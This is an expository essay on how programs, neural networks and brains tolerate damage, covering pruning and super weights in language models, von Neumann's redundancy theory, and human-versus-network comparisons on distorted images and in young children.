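A short conventional program that averages a list of marks shows why one lost instruction can do so much harm. The program sets a total to zero, adds the current mark, moves to the next, repeats these last two steps to the end of the list, and divides the total by the number of marks. Without the instruction to move on, it adds the first mark for ever, and without the division, it reports the total as the average. Each instruction does a job that no other does, and the later ones rely on its result.

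Large programs are less fragile than this suggests, because any one run uses only some of their code, and some instructions make no difference to the result. In 2014 Eric Schulte and colleagues made small random changes to the code of 22 programs and found that over 30% of the changes did not affect whether the programs passed their tests. People usually assume that software tolerates far less change than that, but most of the changes still did damage.

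Neural networks tolerate damage for a different reason, which is easiest to see in a kind of network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. Every unit is on (+1) or off (−1) and has a connection to every other unit. To store a pattern, one adds xᵢxⱼ to the weight between units i and j, where xᵢ and xⱼ are their values in that pattern. Each unit then adds up the signals it receives and turns on if the total is positive. Suppose there are 100 units and one stored pattern. When the network is in that pattern, unit i receives

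Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ = Σⱼ xᵢxⱼxⱼ = 99xᵢ,

because xⱼxⱼ is always 1. All 99 connections push the unit towards its correct value. If 30 of them disappear, the other 69 still push the same way.

Storing four more unrelated patterns in the same weights adds interference, typically about √(99 × 4), or 20, which is small compared with a push of 99. Losing half the connections at random reduces the push to about 50 and the interference to about 14, and only about one unit in 5,000 takes the wrong value. With nine-tenths gone, the push is about 10 and the interference about 6, and roughly one unit in 17 takes the wrong value. The memory fades gradually because no single connection holds any of the patterns. However, keeping this spare capacity means storing few patterns. Hopfield found that recall broke down once the number of patterns reached about 15% of the number of units.

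In *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), David Rumelhart and James McClelland argued that one of the main attractions of neural networks as models of the mind was graceful degradation, in which performance declines gradually as damage increases. In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice compared a damaged network directly with brain-injured patients. They trained it to produce the meanings of 40 short words from their spellings, then removed connections or units in various places. The damaged network sometimes gave the meaning of a similar-looking word and sometimes that of a word related in meaning. People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain injury, make the same mixture of errors. The network was tiny, but it showed that a damaged program could lose part of an ability and make errors like those of human patients.

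### Deleting parts of a language model

Engineers now routinely prune large language models, deleting some of their connections, or weights, so that they cost less to run. *AutoAssumption* (2026) gives the perplexity of pruned versions of LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with about seven billion weights. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely candidates to which a model narrows down the next word, so lower is better. The intact model had a perplexity of 5.68. Wanda, a widely used pruning method, raised it only to 5.70 after deleting 10% of the weights and to 6.39 after deleting 40%. Simply deleting the smallest weights raised it to 8.59 at 40%.

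The losses become serious beyond that. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared deleting weights from LLaMA-2-7B, a later model of the same size, all at once with Wanda and in 32 stages with some retraining after each. The table gives average accuracy over seven tests.

| Weights deleted | All at once | In stages, with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 60.2% |
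| 70% | 35.3% | 49.2% |
| 80% | 32.3% | 44.5% |
| 90% | 32.6% | 38.8% |

A model that has collapsed completely still scores about 32% or 33% by guessing. Measured above that baseline, the gradually pruned model kept about 60% of its ability after losing 70% of its weights, and a little under a quarter after losing 90%. The researchers also compared sudden and gradual deletion with the same amount of retraining. Gradual deletion did better, and its advantage grew with the share of weights removed. The difference is strikingly similar to that between strokes and slow-growing tumours, although the mechanisms may have little in common.

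Readjusting the surviving weights helps even after sudden damage. In *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025), pruning raised the perplexity of LLaMA-3-8B from 5.83 to 8.96, and readjustment lowered it to about 7.75. *Small LLMs* (2026) describes a model that was nearly useless after losing half its weights. After retraining on 50 billion tokens (pieces of text), it performed as well as models that had also been pruned by half, but with methods that did less initial harm.

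Pruning isn't much like an injury, though. Engineers remove the weights that seem to matter least, while a stroke destroys whatever the blocked artery was supplying. The figures show that language models can do without many of their weights, but not how well they would work after damage that nobody had chosen.

Some weights in large language models are indispensable. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set a single weight in LLaMA-7B to zero. The model's perplexity rose from 5.67 to 1,211, its average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and it produced gibberish. When they instead removed 7,000 other large weights, accuracy fell only to 69.2%. They found between one and six of these "super weights" in each of the models they listed.

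The weight matters so much because it multiplies an already large signal into an enormous one in an early layer, and connections that skip over layers carry this signal through the rest of the network. One effect is to keep down the probability of very common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top choice was "the", at 9.0%. When Yu's team left the weight out but restored the enormous signal by hand, the model recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the signal explains only part of the damage.

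Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test. Deleting the weights that Yu's team listed greatly worsened the perplexity of all five models they tried it on. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, although accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A model may still pick the right answer from a short list when it can no longer write a sentence. Deleting two weights from each of five other models had no effect, and Subramanian and colleagues concluded that not all language models have super weights. But they chose those weights by size alone, and Yu's team had already shown that many very large weights are unimportant, so the second group of models may have super weights that nobody has located.

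Wesel (2025) gives better evidence that the weakness depends on design in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a small test on a company blog. He looked at mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only a few of their many subnetworks, or "experts". Three of the four models he tested still wrote coherent text after he deleted the likeliest candidates for super weights, while the fourth, Qwen3-MoE, broke down. He thinks this is because training usually spreads the work across experts, but Qwen3's method let them specialise more. He didn't test this by training new models. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had already reported that a very small number of experts are pivotal in such models, and Wesel found Qwen3's super weights inside those same experts.

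Brains also have indispensable parts. A small stroke in the brainstem can put someone in a coma. But even a small stroke destroys a vast number of cells and connections, and nothing known about the brain suggests that losing one synapse, the closest counterpart to a weight, could stop a person from speaking. In this respect brains differ from some trained networks, which depend on a single weight although nobody designed them to.

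### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

Engineers had a theory of how to avoid such dependence long before language models existed. The mathematician John von Neumann's 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (published in 1956), treated error as a normal part of how a machine works. His basic idea was to give the same input to several identical machines and accept the answer that most of them produce.

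Take three copies of a machine, each of which gives the wrong answer with probability 0.1. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies fail, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028.

If three copies each fail independently with probability η, von Neumann's formula gives the probability that their majority vote is wrong as 3η² − 2η³. When each copy is wrong one time in ten, the vote is wrong less than three times in a hundred. With five such copies, the vote is wrong only if at least three fail, and the probability of that is 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001, or about 0.009.

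The part that counts the votes can fail too. If it errs with probability ε, the chance of a wrong final answer becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

With three copies that each fail 10% of the time and a vote counter that errs 1% of the time, the majority answer is wrong about 3.7% of the time. If the vote counter also errs 10% of the time, the figure rises to 12.2%, which is worse than using one copy alone. Von Neumann showed that if vote counters err one time in six or more, repeated voting drives the answers towards a coin toss. His first complete construction needed parts that err less than 0.73% of the time, and it roughly tripled in size with each step in the computation. A chain of ten steps would take about 59,000 parts, so he called the procedure impractical.

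His alternative, multiplexing, carries every signal on a large bundle of lines and counts it as "yes" if nearly all of them are active. From time to time, the machine groups the lines in threes and replaces each group with its majority value. If 20% of the lines are wrong, one round leaves about 10% wrong, a second about 3%, and a third about 0.3%, provided the vote counters work and the machine shuffles the lines between rounds. Then only many simultaneous faults can make the whole machine fail.

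All these figures assume that failures are independent. Three copies of the same faulty program will all vote for the same wrong answer. Having different people write the copies helps less than expected. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported on 27 versions of a program written by people working separately. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance.

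Von Neumann did not think he had explained the brain. Warren McCulloch, one of the first scientists to model neurons mathematically, recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his result because it required better neurons than one could expect in real brains. McCulloch's *The Stability of Biological Systems* reports that von Neumann used to ask how he could drink three glasses of whiskey, enough to change the thresholds of his neurons, and still think. Alcohol reaches all the neurons together, so their errors are not independent and a majority vote gives little protection.

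### Repair

Redundancy hides faults but doesn't repair them. Suppose that each of three copies has a 10% chance every year of breaking down permanently. After one year, the chance that at least two have broken down is 2.8%, as before. After seven years, that chance is 53%, while the chance that any given copy has broken down is 52%, so a single machine would have been slightly more reliable. The computer scientist Peter Gács (1986) made a related point about memory, that information stored in unreliable parts decays unless something actively maintains it.

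Living brains do some of this maintenance. They constantly replace their molecules, and they strengthen or grow connections with use, although an adult's cortex replaces few if any of its dead neurons. A stroke patient who practises speaking uses the same ability to learn that she had before the injury. Most language models have no equivalent, because their weights stay fixed after training. The pruned models recovered because engineers noticed the loss, supplied text and ran the training procedure again. This is the strongest remaining form of the contrast, but it concerns how people currently run these systems. The training procedure can already repair a pruned network, and the open problem is how to run it safely without supervision.

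Engineers can also repair machines from stored copies. Large data stores keep several copies of each file and automatically make a new one when a disc fails. A language model is a file of weights, so an operator who finds a damaged weight can load a clean copy and restore exactly what was lost. No treatment restores exactly what a person loses in a stroke. The claim that programs stop when they lose a part is true of much ordinary code running without a backup, but false of many neural networks and of systems designed to survive faults.

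## Recognising distorted and unusual pictures

The picture can also be damaged while the brain or network is intact. Adults usually recognise a car through heavy snow or a chair in a blurred photograph, and since the mid-2010s researchers have been testing whether neural networks can do the same. The answer has changed more than once. The research began with a comparison on ordinary, undamaged photographs, in which the networks appeared to outperform people.

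### One annotator and a thousand categories

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that online workers sorted into over 20,000 categories. From 2010 to 2017 its organisers ran a yearly competition on 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million photographs for training. A program could suggest five categories for each test photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winner's error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when a deep neural network first won, then to 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017.

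People often compare these figures with a human error rate of 5.1%. That rate comes from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account by Olga Russakovsky and colleagues, and is one person's score on 1,500 test photographs. A second person, with less practice, got 12.0% wrong. Both people labelled the same 204 photographs, and neither was right on 2.4% of them. GoogLeNet, the winning network of 2014, got 4.9% of those 204 wrong.

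In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (February 2015), Kaiming He and colleagues reported a network with an error of 4.94% and claimed the first published result better than the human one. (The textbook credits ResNet, which the same researchers built later that year.) The lead was too small to mean much. The person's 5.1% error was about 77 mistakes on 1,500 photographs, and with a sample of that size their long-run error could easily have been anywhere from 4% to 6%. ResNet's 3.57% error was more clearly better than the human result, though that result still came from one person.

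The win was also at an unusual task, since the 1,000 categories include 120 breeds of dog. The annotator had practised beforehand and used a screen that showed 13 sample photographs for each category. Many human mistakes still came from confusing similar categories or not realising that a category existed, so the test partly measured vocabulary. He's team thought their network might just be better at fine distinctions such as dog breeds, and they warned that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general. Their network had a 49% error rate on letter openers. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that about 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set were wrong, which makes small differences between low error rates hard to interpret.

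The biggest limitation for the argument about novelty is that the test photographs were of the same kind as the training photographs. A network could do very well on the test and still fail on anything slightly different.

### Two kinds of noise

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They removed the vocabulary problem by using only 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. People in a laboratory saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers used the short exposure and the noise to limit the role of the brain's feedback connections, which the networks lack. Most experiments had five or six participants, but each person judged many pictures, giving 82,880 trials in total.

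The researchers distorted the pictures in twelve ways. Three leading networks of the time did about as well as people when the colour was removed or altered. People did slightly better when the contrast was low, and much better when the pictures were blurred, rotated or covered in random noise. As the pictures got worse, people went on using all 16 answers about equally often, whereas the networks increasingly gave the same few. With strong noise, for example, ResNet-152 labelled almost every picture a bottle.

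To test whether the networks only lacked practice, the team trained new ones on distorted pictures. A network trained on a particular distortion did far better than people on it, but the skill hardly transferred to other distortions. Uniform noise makes every pixel randomly lighter or darker, and salt-and-pepper noise turns some pixels black or white. The two look much alike to a person, yet a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than guessing on uniform noise. Training on many distortions at once didn't solve this either. Networks trained on eight kinds of picture scored between 11% and 14% on a noise left out of their training, while guessing scores about 6% and a network trained on that noise scored over 70%.

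The comparison lacks human data on salt-and-pepper noise. The researchers relied on informal impressions that it is about as hard for people as uniform noise. People also have a lifetime of experience with rain, snow and bad light, but they still handled many artificial distortions that they are unlikely to have met before. The gap was real for the networks of 2018. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the number of possible distortions is unlimited, so nobody could train a network on all of them. Dreyfus had objected to lists of rules on similar grounds.

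### Chairs on their sides

A picture can also be unusual without being distorted. In 2019 Andrei Barbu and colleagues published ObjectNet, a set of 50,000 photographs of household objects. Because photographs on the web tend to show things in typical places and from typical angles, they paid people to photograph objects at home following instructions, such as to lay a chair on its side or put a hammer on a bed. Networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

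Odd poses caused only some of the difficulty. Clutter also contributed, since Ali Borji recovered a good part of the loss by cutting the objects out of their surroundings and testing networks on those alone. The remaining loss shrank quickly. In 2021 OpenAI compared its CLIP program, which had learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the web, with an older network trained on ImageNet. Although both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, the older network scored 32.6% on ObjectNet and CLIP scored 72.3%.

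### What more data did

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) repeated the laboratory comparison on a larger scale, with 90 people, 85,120 trials and 52 networks. Its 17 sets of pictures kept most of the earlier distortions and added sketches, silhouettes, outlines, photographs redone in the style of a painting, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

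ResNet-50, trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, averaged 55.9%. A large vision transformer, trained on 14 million pictures, reached 73.3%, more than people scored. This newer design cuts the picture into patches and relates them to one another. Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on 300 million pictures, reached 82.9%. People still did better on five of the 17 sets: sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures and the mixtures of shape and texture. In all five, surface texture is missing, weakened or misleading, so people probably rely more on shape.

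The amount of training data had the largest effect on accuracy. Learning without labels made little difference by itself, and training networks to resist images altered to fool them made the networks worse at ordinary distortions. The researchers had mixed feelings, because they had hoped that ideas from the study of human vision would matter and found it rather disappointing that conventional networks mostly needed more pictures. They also noted that people might have done better with more than 200 milliseconds.

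So the pessimism of 2018 was overdone. Training a network on every possible distortion was impossible but also unnecessary, since large collections of pictures improved performance on distortions that engineers had not deliberately added. The networks may have learned to recognise objects in a way that survives new kinds of damage. Or the damage may not have been new to them, because a collection of several hundred million pictures from the web already contains many blurred, grainy and colourless ones. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged the second possibility for CLIP. They thought its training pictures probably included some with low contrast or no colour, but not the stranger distortions they tested.

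### Pictures made to be new

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, set out to separate the two explanations. LAION is a public collection of captioned pictures from the web that many networks learn from. The researchers searched it for the distortions in ImageNet-C, a widely used test of robustness that adds noise, blur, bad weather and digital damage to ImageNet photographs, and easily found similar pictures. A network trained on LAION has therefore practised for that test. They then designed six distortions strange enough to be rare or absent on the web:

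- mosaic, which replaces small tiles of the picture with bits of other photographs of a similar colour;
- glitched, which shifts horizontal bands sideways and pulls the colours apart;
- vertical lines, which redraws the picture in short, bent vertical strokes;
- geometric shapes, which covers it with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles and stars;
- stickers, which pastes 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs over it;
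- luminance checkerboard, which makes alternate squares of a grid much lighter or darker.

Each distortion comes in five strengths. The researchers applied them all to 273 photographs in each of 16 categories, which makes about 131,000 pictures.

Li's team offered three kinds of evidence that these pictures are new. First, the search found counterparts in LAION for the old distortions. Second, networks that scored high on ImageNet-C mostly did worse on LAION-C, and their scores there varied widely. Third, a standard measure of how far apart two collections are, based on the features a network extracts from them, was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C but about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. The second is the weakest evidence, since a picture can be hard because it is unfamiliar or because the distortion has destroyed the object. To rule out the latter, the team trained a network on 336,000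 distorted pictures. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, and to about 90% or more on the others, so most of the pictures still contained enough information to be recognised. But the distance measure has no threshold above which a picture counts as new, so the evidence shows that LAION-C is further from the training data than earlier tests were, not that it is wholly outside it.

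The choice of pictures also matters, because a test built from one side's failures can create a gap by itself, as Funke and colleagues had shown with cropped photographs. Li's team chose their distortions after trial runs, partly because networks did badly on them, and set the highest strength so that either people or a typical network did no better than chance. These choices probably favoured people, if they favoured either side.

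They tested 58 vision networks, the multimodal models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 19 students. Each student judged 600 pictures. This time the students could look at each picture for two and a half seconds, more than twelve times as long as in the earlier studies, and earned a bonus for doing well. The table gives average accuracy in percent over the five strengths. EVA-G, a very large vision transformer, had the highest overall score.

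| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 34.9 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 65.1 | 46.2 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 45.4 | 37.0 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 | 38.1 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
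| Overall | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 54.1 | 50.2 |

EVA-G's overall lead is large, but nearly all of it comes from the last three distortions. It was no better than the average person on mosaics and glitched pictures, where people beat most of the other networks. The best person outperformed every network on vertical lines at the highest strength. A related network, EVA-02, did better than the average person on all six distortions, but the best person beat it on mosaics and, by half a point, on glitched pictures. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so the "best person" overall score of 55.2% is an average of different people's top scores.

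The networks' advantage on stickers and geometric shapes may not come from recognising the object, which is what the test was meant to measure. At the highest strength, these distortions cover more than 90% of the object. Li's team suspect that the networks use what remains of the background, as someone might guess "boat" from a strip of water, but they didn't test this.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored above the average person overall but well below the best specialised networks, and both fell short of the average person on mosaics and glitched pictures. The specialised networks probably did better partly because engineers had tuned them on ImageNet's training photographs, and LAION-C's photographs also come from ImageNet. The kinds of object and the style of photography therefore matched their training, and only the damage was new. Both multimodal models date from 2024 and have had several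 successors, so their scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Newer models are harder to test fairly, because LAION-C has been public since 2025 and may be in the web data used to train them.

People did poorly on several of these distortions, and the best networks did better. These results are strong evidence against the claim that programs fail on anything unlike their training data while people cope. They don't cover every sort of novelty, though, because all the pictures showed familiar kinds of thing and the only task was to choose one of 16 names.

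### Getting different pictures wrong

Two observers with the same accuracy may make their mistakes on the same pictures or on entirely different ones. To tell these cases apart, researchers use error consistency, written κ (kappa):

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two observers agree on a picture, in this sense, if both get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose each is right on 80% of the pictures. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the pictures and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so their expected agreement is 0.68. Now suppose that they actually agree on 0.84. Then

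κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5.

Two observers each miss 20 out of 100 pictures, and they both miss 12 of the same pictures, compared with the 4 expected by chance. A κ of 1 would mean that they miss exactly the same pictures, and a κ of 0 would mean that their misses overlap no more than expected by chance.

In the 2021 experiments, Noisy Student had by far the highest accuracy, nearly double the 43.4% of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. But its mistakes were hardly more like people's than AlexNet's were, with an average κ with people of 0.169 compared with 0.165. CLIP had the highest κ of the 52 networks, at 0.281, and an accuracy of 70.8%.

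One technical objection to comparing these values is that an observer much more accurate than people has to disagree with them on the pictures only people miss, so κ cannot reach 1. This limit doesn't explain Noisy Student's score, because if people averaged 70% accuracy, which is a rough guess, κ could still be as high as about 0.65.

The more accurate networks made more human-like mistakes on the five sets where people were ahead, but not on the other twelve. On sketches, a few of them agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. Networks often agreed closely among themselves. On sketches, κ was 0.74 between ResNet-50 and a network of a different design when both had learned from ImageNet, but only 0.44 between two copies of ResNet-50 trained on different pictures. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that networks trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts,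 features that happen to go with the right answer in those pictures but may not elsewhere.

Li's team found low κ values for LAION-C too, with no network much above 0.4, and concluded that networks had become better without becoming more like people. But no two participants saw the same picture, so there is no way to calculate how well people agree with each other on that test. Without that figure, a κ of 0.4 is hard to judge, because people also make careless mistakes and differ in what they notice.

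Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, made the missing comparison. They tested 31 networks on 14 of the 17 sets and used the human answers from 2021, where several people had judged each picture. They also grouped the pictures by how much a distortion lowered human accuracy, so that they could compare a mild blur with an amount of noise that people found equally hard. They left out the pictures on which people were guessing, because mistakes on those pictures are uninformative.

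People agreed with one another more than with almost any network, even on mildly distorted pictures. The most consistently human-like networks were those trained on pictures together with text, such as CLIP. On mild distortions, convolutional networks made more human-like mistakes than vision transformers did, although the transformers are usually more accurate on clear pictures. On severe distortions, the transformers' mistakes were more human-like, and under heavy blur or noise the convolutional networks' κ with people fell almost to zero. Xu and colleagues also compared which wrong answer each observer gave. With mild distortions, several networks came close to people on this measure, which suggests that people and networks mistake some damaged pictures for the same wrong thing.

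Xu's team take the gap in κ as evidence that people and networks rely on different features of a picture. That is the natural reading, but κ depends only on which pictures each observer gets wrong, so it cannot identify the features. The human data are also limited, since most distortions were tested on four people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The networks trained on pictures and text were CLIP and similar programs, which are much simpler than the multimodal models of 2026.

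Even so, the difference makes a network's mistakes harder to anticipate than a person's. A driver can guess when another driver will have trouble seeing, because fog and glare affect them both. A network may fail on a picture that looks clear to people, even if it is more accurate on average.

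## Young children against vision networks

The argument against general AI is about small children, who have had far less practice than adults at recognizing damaged pictures. Adults' skill might come from decades of practice, just as the best networks' skill seems to come from training on enormous collections of pictures. But if a five-year-old does almost as well as an adult, experience can't be the whole explanation.

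### Spilled salt and pepper

Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 from schools in Bern, along with nine adults. They adapted the 16-category task that Geirhos and others had used with adults, showing each picture for 300 milliseconds instead of 200 and letting the children answer by pointing to icons on a sheet. The children pretended to be spies, detectives, scientists or safari guides in training, and could stop after any block of 20 pictures.

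One group saw pictures with salt-and-pepper noise on up to 35% of the pixels. The experimenters said that somebody had spilled salt and pepper on the pictures. Another group saw pictures with smeared and warped outlines, which the experimenters said someone had left out in the rain.

Accuracy rose with age, mostly between the 4–6 and 7–9 age groups. But the youngest children also did worse on undamaged pictures. They recognised only 36% of the clocks, compared with 97% for adults, though they were nearly as good as adults at aeroplanes and cars. To separate robustness from vocabulary, Huber's team divided each group's accuracy on damaged pictures by its accuracy on undamaged ones. On this measure, someone who drops from 80% to 40% is as robust as someone who drops from 100% to 50%. The youngest children were then almost as robust as the adults. They seem to have learned fewer categories,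 but to have recognised the ones they knew about as robustly as adults did.

That ratio is generous to the children because it leaves out how many pictures they got wrong overall. *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* cites earlier studies in which recognition under clutter, noise and unusual lighting did not reach adult levels until at least the age of ten. Huber's team also tested small samples, with only three adults and 11 to 15 of the youngest children for each kind of damage. They used only pictures that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments, which probably favoured people over networks.

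Even so, the 4–6-year-olds clearly outperformed two networks trained on ImageNet. But networks trained on much larger collections came close to adults and sometimes beat them.

The children also approached the task more like adults than like networks. On pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, 4–6-year-olds went by shape in 88% of answers that matched either object, adults in 97%, and no network in more than 58%. On noisy pictures, error consistency (κ) averaged 0.36 between people of different ages and 0.13 between people and networks.

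### How many pictures a child has seen

Huber's team then estimated how much visual experience the children had had. Human eyes rest on one spot, jump to another and rest again, and each rest is called a fixation. The youngest group had an average age of 5.13 years and, by the team's reckoning, had been awake for 99.41 million seconds. Children of that age fixate for about 390 milliseconds when they look at pictures, or 2.56 times a second, so

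99.41 million × 2.56 ≈ 254 million fixations.

Few of these fixations show the child anything new, since a toddler may stare at the same cup for a minute. The team therefore made four estimates, counting all or only some fixations as new pictures. The table gives the totals in millions.

| What counts as a new picture | Age 5 | Age 8 | Age 14 | Adult (28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every fixation | 254 | 405 | 779 | 2,024 |
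| Every 3rd fixation (about 1 second) | 85 | 135 | 259 | 675 |
| Every 24th fixation (about 8 seconds) | 10.6 | 16.9 | 32.4 | 84.3 |
| Every 60th fixation (about 20 seconds) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 33.7 |

The study describes the last row as one picture a minute, but the figures count one picture for every 60 fixations. At one picture a minute, a five-year-old would have seen only about 1.7 million pictures.

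The pictures a network sees can also be counted in two ways, as distinct pictures or as total viewings, because training usually goes through the same collection many times. The most robust network, SWAG, learned from 3.6 billion pictures and went through them twice, for 7.2 billion viewings. It scored about 65% on the more heavily damaged pictures, about the same as the 13–15-year-olds. Even if every fixation counts as a new picture, those teenagers had seen 779 million, so the network needed about nine times as many.

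The comparison is much closer for BiT-M, a network trained on 14 million pictures, each shown 30 times, for a total of 420 million viewings. It was about as robust as a six- or seven-year-old. If every fixation counts as a viewing, a child of that age has had between 254 and 405 million, not far below the network's total. If we count one picture a second instead, the child has had 85 to 135 million, and the network used three to five times as many.

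Huber's team thought it fairer to compare the two lower estimates with the number of different pictures in a network's training collection. BiT-M's 14 million is about what a child of six or seven has seen at one picture every eight seconds, so the gap disappears. If the child is counted as seeing a new picture every second but the network's repeats are not counted, the child needed at least six times as many pictures as the network. The team did not favour that comparison, but it shows how much the result depends on how pictures are counted.

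The estimate of waking time matters less. It averages nearly 15 hours a day since birth, which seems high for a young child, given that the study uses a figure of 11.5 hours for babies. An average of 12.5 hours would lower all the figures for five-year-olds by about 15%.

A more basic problem is that a photograph isn't equivalent to a moment of a child's life. A child who turns a cup over for eight seconds sees it move, from many angles and with both eyes. But the child sees only one cup in one kitchen, while 14 million photographs from the web show an enormous variety of objects and places. Most of those photographs also came with labels, and nobody names everything a child looks at. The estimate is good evidence that children don't need billions of pictures, but it gives little support for any particular ratio between how much children and machines need to see.

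### Outlines in a tenth of a second

Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024), in *Fast and robust visual recognition young children*, removed most of the picture instead of adding noise to it. They showed 128 children aged 3 to 5 outlines of objects for 100 to 300 milliseconds, with masking patterns before and after. Roughly a third of the children saw complete outlines, a third saw distorted ones, and a third saw outlines with parts deleted. Each child chose between two answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

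Four- and five-year-olds did better than guessing with every kind of outline at every speed. Their average was always at least 0.63 standard deviations above 50%, which would put about three children in four above 50% if the scores followed a bell curve. Three-year-olds did better than guessing with complete outlines at every speed, but reliably did so only at 200 milliseconds with distorted outlines and at 250 milliseconds with deleted ones. The groups are small once divided by age, outline and speed, so the three-year-olds' failures may not mean much.

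The researchers compared the children with six networks, four with a first stage modelled on the brain's primary visual area and two high-performing networks of conventional design. For each pair of objects, the researchers trained a simple classifier on a network's responses to photographs of the two, then tested it on the outline. They tried six kinds of classifier with up to 300 training photographs and kept the best result, which favoured the networks. Feedback connections and training on pictures with altered textures each helped. Still, the networks rarely matched four- or five-year-olds. They mostly matched only the youngest children, and only on the fastest displays or the deleted outlines.

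Ayzenberg, Lourenco and two colleagues published the full study, *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children*, in *Science Advances* in July 2025. They reported that children as young as three could recognize objects in sparse and disrupted pictures shown for 100 milliseconds, which goes further than the 2024 results for that age. They also found that some models matched the children, but only after training on more examples of objects than a child could ever experience. Temple University's announcement, *New research reveals superior visual perception in humans compared with AI* (2025), claims that the children outperformed the best computer vision models available but adds, more informatively, that models with more visual experience than any human could have did better.

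Outlines also suit people. Adults beat the most accurate networks on sketches and silhouettes too, and a four-year-old has probably seen hundreds of line drawings in picture books, while such networks learn mainly from photographs. Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective* describes an experiment in which young children picked out familiar objects from silhouettes about as well as from realistic pictures, but did worse with blurred pictures or small patches of detail.

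These studies undermine the claim that children can recognise things that machines can't, because networks with enough training reached the children's accuracy. This result doesn't cover visual puzzles such as those in the BabyVision test. The claim that children learn from far fewer examples still holds, though the size of the difference is very uncertain. In the announcement, Ayzenberg likewise called human vision "far more data efficient than current AI".

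### Training machines on a child's view

One way to test whether the difference lies in the amount of data is to give a machine only what a child gets. Several families have let researchers record their children's lives with cameras worn on the children's heads. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of this video from one child, equal to about five days of waking life.

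Vong and Lake (2025) explain the method in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*. One part of the network turns a video frame into a list of numbers, and another part does the same for the speech at that moment. Training makes the two lists more similar when the frame and speech come from the same moment and less similar when they don't. A parent who says "ball" may be looking at something else, but over time the word occurs with balls more often than with anything else, so the lists for the word and for images of balls gradually come to match.

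The researchers tested the network by giving it a word and four frames to choose from. *GAVAGAI* (2026) reports that it chose correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, which is impressive for five days of experience. But the test used 22 common categories and frames of the same child's surroundings, so the correct frame might show an object from the training video, such as the same ball. The network did only modestly well on 64 categories of objects from outside the recordings.

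The earlier result might have depended on the choice of child, so Vong and Lake repeated the work with all three children in the same collection, using software to transcribe about 500 hours of video. Networks trained separately on each child's recordings all learned to connect words with objects. Another objection is that a network can go through its recordings many times in any order, whereas a child lives through events once. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) reports that a network can still learn such connections from a single pass in the original order.

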